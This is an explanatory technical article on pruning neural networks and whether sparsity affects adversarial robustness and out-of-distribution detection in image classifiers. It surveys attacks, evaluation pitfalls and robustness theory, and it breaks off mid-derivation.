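# Sparsity, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection in neural networks

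## What pruning, adversarial inputs and out-of-distribution detection are

Pruning removes parts of a neural network to make it smaller. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. Many weights matter little once training is over. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without reducing its accuracy. Pruning has since become a standard way to fit networks onto devices with little memory or power.

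A working system needs more than clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary test images. It should also withstand inputs that someone has altered to make the network fail, and flag inputs unlike anything in the training data instead of guessing. Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022) studied both problems together in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* and claimed that sparsity "can make networks more robust and better anomaly detectors".

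### Pruning

Suppose a network has $p$ weights, collected in a list $w$. A mask $m$ is a list of $p$ zeros and ones, and the pruned network uses the weights $m \odot w$, the entry-by-entry product. For example, the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) turns the weights (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02) into (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). The pruned network is a subnetwork of the original, dense network. Its sparsity $s$ is the share of weights removed, which is 50% in this example.

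The ideal mask would leave the lowest loss at the chosen sparsity. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the problem as

$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(m \odot w,\, x_i,\, y_i), \qquad k = \lfloor p(1-s) \rfloor$$

where $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the training inputs and their correct labels. Trying every mask is hopeless: with 100 weights and half of them to go, there are already about $10^{29}$ candidates. Practical methods therefore give each weight a score and drop the lowest. The simplest score is the weight's absolute size. Lowest-magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, and *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a long survey of the field, counts it among the most effective criteria as well as the simplest. The survivors usually need retraining to make up for what has gone. On AlexNet,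 Han and colleagues saw accuracy start to fall with a third of the connections left if they skipped this step, and only at about a tenth if they retrained.

A mask can remove individual weights anywhere in the network (unstructured pruning) or whole neurons, channels or filters (structured pruning). A filter is a small block of weights that an image network slides across the picture, and a channel is the map of responses it produces. Unstructured pruning leaves the weight matrices the same shape, so ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) therefore classes it as a speed-up only with special hardware or software. Structured pruning gives smaller matrices, which run faster on any hardware, but it usually loses some accuracy because a regular pattern limits which weights can be removed. *Why is the State of Neural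 Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) notes that structured pruning typically does worse than unstructured pruning at equal sparsity. Some patterns fall in between, such as 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The sparse tensor cores in NVIDIA's Ampere chips can exploit this pattern.

The percentage of neurons removed is not directly comparable to the percentage of weights removed. Removing 80% of the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers removes 96% of the weights between them, because only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of those weights connect two remaining neurons.

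The pruner also has to decide how much to remove from each layer. Local pruning removes the same percentage of weights from every layer. Global pruning sets one percentage for the whole network, and the scores determine how much each layer loses. Layers differ greatly in how much pruning they can tolerate. Han and colleagues, who set a separate threshold for each layer by hand, kept 84% of the weights in AlexNet's first convolutional layer and 9% in its largest fully connected one. Keeping 11% of every layer, the average over their whole network, would have removed 89% of the first layer's weights instead of 16%. Global pruning adapts to such differences, but it can also remove all of a layer's weights, a failure called layer collapse.

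Pruning methods also differ in when they prune. The classic method trains the network, prunes it, and then retrains it. Other methods prune during training, either alternating between the two or doing both at once. Pruning before training picks the mask while the weights are still random and trains only the subnetwork, which saves compute in training as well as in running the network.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a randomly initialised dense network contains a subnetwork that matches the whole network's test accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights, in at most the same number of training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its starting weights happen to suit it to training.

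To find a winning ticket, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and repeated the cycle. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the tickets matched the original network's accuracy until about 3% of the weights were left. With the same masks but new random weights, accuracy fell below the original when 21% were left. (Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the share of weights kept, the reverse of the usage here.) The essay *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes follow-up work on bigger networks, where they had to reset the weights to values from 1% to 7% of the way through training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems. The hypothesis concerns accuracy on clean inputs, so a winning ticket might do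 better or worse than the original network on attacked ones.

### Adversarial inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make image classifiers fail by changing a picture so little that a person hardly notices. They searched for the smallest change that would push a picture into a wrong class, and found one for every network and sample they tried. These changes lower accuracy far more than random noise does. On digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while a classifier still got about half the images right after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable.

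An adversarial input is an input changed in this way within a stated limit, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, the two common limits are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

The ℓ∞ norm caps the change to each value separately, so the attacker may alter all of them at once. The ℓ2 norm caps the total length of the change, which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread thinly. A budget therefore means almost nothing unless its norm is stated. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, where the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. This lets each of the 3,072 colour values in an image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours) change by up to 8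 of the 255 steps of brightness. An ℓ2 budget of 8/255 allows far less change, about 0.14 of a step per value if spread evenly.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack makes any network look robust. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that shifts every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and brings the result back inside the budget after each one. AutoAttack runs four different attacks and needs no tuning.

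The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the allowed change to an input $x$ with label $y$ that increases the loss most. The defender then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average, which is the outer minimum. In practice, each training step first attacks the current batch of inputs, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to do better on the attacked versions. The added attacks make training much slower than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, which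 at first sight suggests that pruning 90% of the weights would make a network less robust.

### Out-of-distribution detection

A classifier can only give answers from a fixed list. A CIFAR-10 network shown a photograph of a house number will label it as some animal or vehicle. An input like this, from a different source than the training data, is out-of-distribution (OOD), and OOD detection is the task of noticing it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for the task, separates near cases from far ones. Pictures of apples and bottles are near for a CIFAR-10 network because they also show single objects. Digits and textures are far, which makes them easier to detect. A blurred photograph of a dog does not count as OOD, because "dog" is still the right answer. Ayle and colleagues use "anomaly" more broadly, to cover adversarial inputs, images corrupted by blurring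 or other means, and OOD inputs.

Nearly every detector computes a score for the input and compares it with a threshold. The baseline score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it needs nothing beyond the classifier itself. A classifier produces one raw number $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

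$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Raw outputs of (4, 1, 0) give an MSP of 0.94, and (2, 1, 0) give 0.67. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The MSP is poor as a literal measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed pure random noise to a digit classifier, the average MSP was 91%. But real digits tended to score even higher, so the MSP still separated them from noise fairly well.

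Researchers usually use two metrics to measure how well a score separates normal inputs from OOD ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random normal input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

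Suppose 18 of 20 normal inputs score above 0.90 and the other two score 0.60 and 0.40, while five OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.30. AUROC is the share of the 100 possible pairs of one normal and one OOD input in which the normal input scores higher. That happens in all 90 pairs involving the 18 high scorers, three involving the input at 0.60 and one involving the input at 0.40, so AUROC is 94%. Accepting 19 of the 20 normal inputs requires a threshold of 0.60, which two of the five OOD inputs also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. If the normal input at 0.60 had scored 0.95, AUROC would have risen only to 96%, but FPR95 would have fallen to zero.

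A detector can look excellent by AUROC and mediocre by FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports that MSP, tested on a CIFAR-10 network against crops from another image collection, had an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR95 of 34.7%.

Papers also differ on which class they call "positive", which makes their false positive rates easy to misread. Liang and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. AUROC is the same either way, but under Zhang and colleagues' convention the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, catching all five OOD inputs means wrongly flagging two of the 20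 normal inputs, a rate of 10%, compared with 40% under the other convention.

### What "more robust" can mean

Ayle and colleagues asked how sparsity affects a network beyond its test accuracy, and whether a trained dense network already contains sparse subnetworks that are more robust and better at detection. They also asked whether sparsity helps ensembles (several networks whose outputs are averaged), Bayesian networks and generative models, and whether the scores that pruning methods give to weights can reveal anomalous inputs. For the broad comparison, they applied eight pruning methods to ResNet18, a mid-sized image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the resulting networks with FGSM and used MSP for detection.

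They reported those results relative to the dense network, so the results bear on one possible meaning of "pruned networks are more robust", which is that a pruned network has higher robust accuracy than its dense parent. If that is true, pruning is a defence and is worth applying even where memory is plentiful.

It can also mean that a pruned network is more robust than a small dense network with the same number of weights. This comparison matters when a memory limit rules out deploying the large parent network. Showing that the pruned network is more robust than its parent is not enough, because a small dense network might also be more robust than the parent. An early result suggests that pruning is better for clean accuracy. Han and colleagues note that shrinking AlexNet's layers reduced accuracy by 4%, while pruning did not reduce it. This result does not show whether pruning is also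 better under attack.

The most modest claim is that a pruned network is no less robust than the original and needs less storage or computation. Adversarial pruning methods, of which Piras and colleagues count 26, pursue this by trying to reach a given sparsity while preserving as much robustness as possible. Matching the original's robustness counts as success if pruning actually saves resources. When the zeroed weights are scattered through the network, pruning may save storage but hardly any time on ordinary hardware.

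Suppose a parent network has a robust accuracy of 50%, its pruned version has 48%, and a small dense network the same size as the pruned one has 43%. Pruning is not a defence here, because it lowered robust accuracy. When memory is limited, though, the pruned network is a better choice than the small dense one. Whether pruning "preserved" robustness depends on how much the two-point loss matters to the person deploying the network.

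The same distinctions apply to OOD detection, with AUROC or FPR95 in place of robust accuracy. A pruned network may flag OOD inputs better than its parent, better than a small dense network, or as well as its parent with less compute. Saving compute can matter more here because some detectors run several networks on each input. A pruned network that is less confident on all inputs may detect exactly as well as before, since AUROC depends only on how a single network ranks its inputs. A network can also improve at detection while becoming less robust, or the reverse.

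The sections below follow the order in which these questions come up for someone who has to prune a network and answer for the result. They cover measuring, predicting from theory, choosing a starting size, pruning, building the detector, and finding out what structured sparsity saves.

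## How to measure whether a pruned network is more robust or a better detector

A robust accuracy figure depends on the attack as much as on the network. Researchers comparing a pruned network with the unpruned original should choose the budget, baselines and attack before pruning, because changing any one of them can reverse the result.

### Setting up the comparison

Measuring robustness starts with specifying the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. Most of the research assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, all the weights and, for a pruned network, the mask. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give an example of a complete claim in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with full white-box access.

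The usual budget can be too large to show a difference between networks. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) describes a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues in which neither the ordinarily trained network nor its pruned version could withstand PGD. If both networks score close to zero, the experiment can't show whether pruning affected robustness, and the comparison needs a smaller budget.

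The comparison needs three baselines: the dense parent, a small dense network the same size as the pruned one, and the dense parent after the same extra training. Researchers easily forget the third, but retraining after pruning sometimes differs from the original training and may change robustness by itself. In a 2021 study reviewed by Pavlitska and colleagues, Jordao and Pedrini fine-tuned their pruned networks on augmented images and found them more robust than the dense references. Unless the dense networks were trained on the same images, the augmentation could account for some of that gain.

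The choice of baseline partly explains why studies disagree. Pavlitska and colleagues found two studies in which pruned networks were much more robust than compact networks of similar size. When the baseline was the dense parent, the same studies supported only the conclusion that a pruned network can be about equally robust.

The attacker must then attack the pruned network itself. Building adversarial inputs once on the dense parent and reusing them on every pruned version is a transfer attack, which favours the pruned networks because only the parent faces inputs made for it. Transfer attacks are also weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Nearly all robust accuracies claimed for pruned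 CIFAR-10 networks are in that range.

An evaluation should report clean and robust accuracy together, because improving one can lower the other. It should also measure both over several training runs with different random seeds, since results vary between runs. Sampling error adds to this variation. At a robust accuracy of 45%, the standard error is about 0.5 points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 points on a subset of 1,000. A one-point advantage from a single run on such a subset is therefore too small to separate two networks.

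### What the attacks do

FGSM takes its single step from the sign of the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel value:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

This works well if the loss rises in a roughly straight line all the way to the edge of the budget. When it curves, the direction that was best at the start may be a poor one by the end. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step of size $\alpha$:

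$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x_t, y))\big)$$

Proj clips each pixel value back into the allowed range. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and running it from several such points makes the attack stronger. FGSM is a weaker attack than PGD, so the FGSM results in Ayle and colleagues' broad comparison are an optimistic measure of all their networks' robustness.

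PGD can fail too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to two causes. The first is the fixed step size, which the tester has to guess. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ are the raw outputs and $p_i$ the softmax probabilities. If the network is almost certain of the right class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole expression vanishes. Multiplying raw outputs of (4, 1, 0) by ten changes none of the network's decisions, but it leaves a probability of only about one part in ten trillion for the other classes, and the attacker has almost no gradient to follow.

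One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had this problem. An improved PGD using cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.7%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.3%. The same attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs brought it down to 41.2%. Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio, is

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

with $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ the largest and third-largest raw outputs. Multiplying all outputs by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction alike and leaves the loss unchanged. This matters for pruning because removing weights and retraining the rest can change the scale of the outputs. A pruned network could then look more or less robust than its parent under plain PGD without any change in how far its inputs are from a wrong answer.

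Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, starting large and halving it whenever progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without adjusting it to any of them. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten points in 13 cases. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause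 training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark, citing its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks.

Minimum-norm attacks reverse the problem. Instead of maximising the loss within a budget, they look for the smallest change that causes an error. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W) does this by maximising

$$L(w, x', y) - \lambda\,\|x' - x\|$$

and searching for the value of $\lambda$ that gives the smallest successful change. The norm needs checking here. C&W and a similar attack, DeepFool, commonly minimise the ℓ2 length, so they are inefficient at finding inputs within an ℓ∞ budget. A network may look robust against them when the attacker has simply optimised the wrong quantity.

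Attack strength may also partly explain why studies disagree about pruning. Pavlitska and colleagues note that, of the studies they reviewed, the two in which pruning alone improved robustness gave no results for PGD. The benefit may be real, but those studies tested it only with attacks such as FGSM, DeepFool and C&W.

### When gradients mislead

An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients are useless, even if adversarial inputs exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and distinguish three causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness while the network is running, and computations so deep that the gradient explodes or vanishes. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

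A fixed mask on the weights introduces none of these problems, because the subnetwork is an ordinary network with some weights at zero, and its gradients are as exact as the unpruned network's. Activation sparsity is different because the set of inactive neurons changes between inputs or between runs. Two defences built on activation sparsity looked strong at first but later failed.

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, silenced neurons at random each time the network ran. In a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$, their method draws neurons $r$ times with replacement, with probabilities proportional to $|h_j|$, and silences every neuron that never comes up. A neuron survives with probability

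$$q_j = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}\right)^{r}$$

and the method divides each survivor by $q_j$ to keep the average signal unchanged. With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the neurons survive 87%, 76%, 59% and 34% of the time. The idea came from game theory, where a player who acts at random is harder to exploit.

Athalye and colleagues pointed out that the original tests had taken only a single gradient step. One step based on one random draw may not reflect the network's average behaviour. They averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031. But Dhillon and Carlini (2020), one author from each side, found in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that Athalye and colleagues' copy of the defence had mistakenly left out a step that averages its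 output over many runs. The 2018 attack failed against the correct version, even with more than 10,000 iterations.

The defence still failed. Dhillon and Carlini noticed that inputs built on the undefended network reached the attacker's chosen class 70% of the time, while direct attacks on the defended network succeeded less than 50% of the time. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. They therefore ran the defended network forward but took gradients from the undefended one, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%. The first evaluation had correctly concluded that the defence was broken, but for the wrong reason. The mistake could be corrected only because both teams had released their code.

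*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) replaced the usual activation function with one that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, a layer whose outputs are (0.50, 0.49, 0.10) passes on (0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output by 0.02, the layer passes on (0, 0.51, 0) instead. Jumps like this occur throughout the network and are meant to make gradients useless to an attacker. For a ResNet18 that keeps a tenth of its activations, the paper claimed a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 13.1% after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training.

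Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around clean images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient describes only the current stretch, not the next jump. To smooth out the jumps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without the sparse activations would have done far better.

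AutoAttack exposed most of this failure. Croce and Hein used it to test an adversarially trained k-winners network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, and measured 18.5%. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while FAB found no adversarial inputs. Exposing the rest of the failure required an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after studying the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences with adaptive attacks, although almost all of them already had some adaptive evaluation, and concluded that nobody can fully automate the design of such attacks.

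Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of misleading gradients:

- One-step attacks beat iterated ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with access.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

All five signs are easy to check on a pruned network, and any one of them is a reason to distrust the robust accuracy. Their absence is weaker evidence that the accuracy can be trusted. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences with misleading gradients show none of the signs.

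### How published results for pruned networks held up

The 2025 journal version of Piras and colleagues' survey reviews the original evaluations of 26 adversarial pruning methods. Only nine evaluations used AutoAttack, often on just a few selected networks, with PGD results reported for the rest. The other 17 relied mainly on PGD, in a few cases because they predated AutoAttack. Three of the 26 used PGD with fewer than ten iterations or an equally weak setting.

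Piras and colleagues then pruned networks with the available code and attacked them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table compares their results with published PGD figures for three methods on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, all with unstructured pruning. RobustBird looks for a mask early in adversarial training, FlyingBird removes and restores weights throughout it, and TwinRep trains each weight as the product of two numbers.

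| Method | Sparsity | Published robust accuracy (PGD) | Re-evaluated (AutoAttack) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| RobustBird | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| FlyingBird | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| TwinRep | 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |
| RobustBird | 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 |
| FlyingBird | 95% | 49.62% | 46.10% | 3.52 |

The two columns reflect different training runs as well as different attacks, because Piras and colleagues trained and pruned these networks afresh. This may account for some of the drop, since their reproductions of two other methods, MAD and RST, fell about 5 and 15 points short of the original results. Still, the stronger attack would be expected to cause drops of about this size. Croce and Hein tested several dense, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in their original form, and many lost three to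 five points when AutoAttack replaced the original evaluation. Most of the drop for the pruned networks is probably due to overestimation in the original results, but working out the exact share would require the original weights.

The drops also vary between methods, enough to change their ranking. At 90% sparsity, TwinRep was slightly ahead of RobustBird in the published figures but slightly behind it in the new ones. Subtracting five points from every old PGD result would not reproduce the new order.

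### Robustness curves

A single budget can hide a good deal. Two networks with 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 may differ greatly at 4/255. A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget, and a minimum-norm attack can produce one in a single run. If $d_i$ is the size of the smallest successful change found for image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ for images that the network already misclassifies, then

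$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_i > \varepsilon}{n}$$

Suppose the smallest changes an attack finds that make a network misclassify five images are 0, 2, 6, 9 and 15, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 1/255, 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. PGD or AutoAttack would need a separate run for each budget. As with any attack, these accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack might find smaller changes.

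None of the 26 methods was published with a full curve of robustness across attack budgets, and only HYDRA was published with results at several budgets. Piras and colleagues drew curves for three of the strongest methods, using a minimum-norm attack whose settings they tuned separately for each network. HARP was the most robust against small changes, HYDRA was the most robust against large ones, and FlyingBird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget that nearly everyone reports. Someone who expects attacks of a different size might reasonably choose a method other than the one ranked first in the benchmark table.

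### Measuring detection

The same three baselines apply to OOD detection, and every network should use the same detection score. Otherwise, an improvement from a better scoring method could be mistaken for a benefit of pruning. OOD tests usually involve no attacker, so the result depends mostly on which OOD inputs the tester picks.

Near and far test sets need separate results. In OpenOOD v1.5, the near sets for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of small object photographs. Suppose pruning raises AUROC on the far sets from 91% to 95% and lowers it on the near sets from 88% to 86%. The average of the two rises by a point, but the pruned network is worse at the harder task. Object photographs also need filtering before use as OOD inputs, since a general collection is likely to contain dogs and trucks, which a CIFAR-10 network ought to recognise.

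Batch size can change the result in two ways. Some detectors compute one score for a whole batch, which is a much easier task if all the inputs in it come from the same source. Suppose the scores of normal and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUROC for the average score of $b$ independent inputs is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(d\sqrt{b/2}\right)$$

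where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 0.5$, a detector that sees one input at a time reaches 64%. Averaging over 16 inputs brings the same score to 92%. That figure is honest if the deployed system really receives batches from a single source, but it is not comparable with a score for single inputs.

The other effect is usually accidental and comes from batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale activations by an average and a spread. In training mode, these are calculated from the current batch, so an image's score depends on the other images in it. If the tester feeds in a batch of only house numbers, the network normalises them against each other, and the score partly reflects how the tester sorted the data. A simple check is to score one image alone and again in a mixed batch, which should give the same score.

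Detectors that train on example outliers also risk leakage. If the test outliers come from the same collection as the training outliers, or a similar one, the detector only has to recognise a familiar source, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that it can detect new kinds of outliers. OpenOOD therefore lists methods that train on outliers separately from those that do not. A milder form of leakage occurs in pruning experiments when a researcher tries ten sparsity levels and reports the one with the best AUROC on the test outliers, because those outliers were used to choose the network. The choice should be based on separate validation outliers.

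A detector with a good AUROC may still raise too many false alarms to be usable. The threshold used for FPR95 is set so that the detector flags 5% of normal inputs. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for every OOD input that arrives, whether or not it catches that input. Pruning would have to improve detection a great deal to make a practical difference at that ratio, and only a test with a realistic proportion of OOD inputs would show the improvement.

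### A checklist for reading a claim

1. If the claim gives no norm or budget, it cannot be compared with anything. If it gives only 8/255, the ranking may not hold at other budgets.
2. If FGSM was the only attack, treat robustness as untested. For an adversarially trained network tested only with PGD, expect AutoAttack to take off a few more points.
3. If the network uses randomness or sparse activations, look for an adaptive attack as well as AutoAttack.
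4. Check which baseline the claim uses, and whether that baseline had the same extra training as the pruned network.
5. Treat a difference of a point or two from a single training run as a tie.
6. For detection, look for the near-OOD result, the number of inputs behind each score, and any outliers used in training or tuning.

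## What theory predicts when weights are removed

An attack has to search for the smallest input change that causes an error. For a linear classifier, a formula gives that change exactly, so the effect of removing a weight is easiest to see there. For deep networks, theorists can only bound the smallest change, and their results seem to contradict each other because different theorists hold different quantities fixed when they remove weights.

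### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and looks at the sign of the total, $w \cdot x$. The smallest change that flips the sign has size

$$d_\infty = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_1} \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_2 = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}$$

depending on the norm that limits the attacker. Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|w\|_2$ is their ℓ2 length. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every input value by $\varepsilon$ at once, which moves the total by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving straight along $w$, which moves it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

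Let $x = w = (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1)$, so the total is 1.64. Dropping the two small weights lowers the total only to 1.62 but lowers $\|w\|_1$ from 2.0 to 1.8, so the ℓ∞ distance rises from 0.82 to 0.90. The small weights supplied about 1% of the total but 10% of the amount by which an ℓ∞ attacker could change it. The ℓ2 distance falls slightly, from 1.281 to 1.273. Here $w$ points exactly along $x$, which is the best direction against an ℓ2 attack, so pruning could only reduce the ℓ2 distance.

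The ℓ∞ gain also depends on the input. With the same weights and $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9)$, the same pruning lowers the distance from 0.54 to 0.50, because the small weights now multiply the largest input values. Magnitude pruning uses only the weights, so it removes the same ones in both cases.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what happens on average over the data. They assume two equally common classes, which the classifier gets right equally often, with accuracy $t$. If $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes, then

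$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w \cdot (\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})}{\|w\|_2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w \cdot (\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}$$

where $r_2$ is the average ℓ2 distance, with misclassified inputs counting as zero, and $r_\infty$ is the accuracy under FGSM, which is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier. They conclude that sparse weights go with ℓ∞ robustness and have no particular connection with ℓ2 robustness, and their tests on handwritten digits followed that pattern.

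The ℓ2 half is an equation, but the ℓ∞ half only gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, equal to clean accuracy times the average ℓ∞ distance divided by the budget. This bound is informative only when the budget is larger than the average distance. For example, with perfect clean accuracy, an average distance of 0.82 and a budget of 0.1, the bound is 820%, and pruning that increased the average distance to 0.90 would raise it to 900%.

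### Lipschitz bounds for deep networks

For a deep network the usual substitute for the exact distance is a guarantee based on the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. Let $z_{\hat y}$ be the raw output for the predicted class, $z_k$ the output for another class, and $L_k$ the Lipschitz constant of $z_{\hat y} - z_k$ for all inputs within a distance $R$ of $x$. No change smaller than

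$$\gamma = \min\left\{\min_{k \ne \hat y} \frac{z_{\hat y} - z_k}{L_k},\; R\right\}$$

can alter the prediction. If the predicted class leads by 2 and the constant is 10, the network is safe against any change up to 0.2 (provided $R$ is at least that large). A smaller constant gives a larger safe radius if the lead stays the same.

Guo and colleagues proved that sparsity lowers a bound on this constant. Their theorem covers networks with ReLU activations, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each weight in hidden layer $j$ survives independently with probability $1 - \alpha_j$, so that $\alpha_j$ is the layer's expected sparsity. For ℓ2 attacks,

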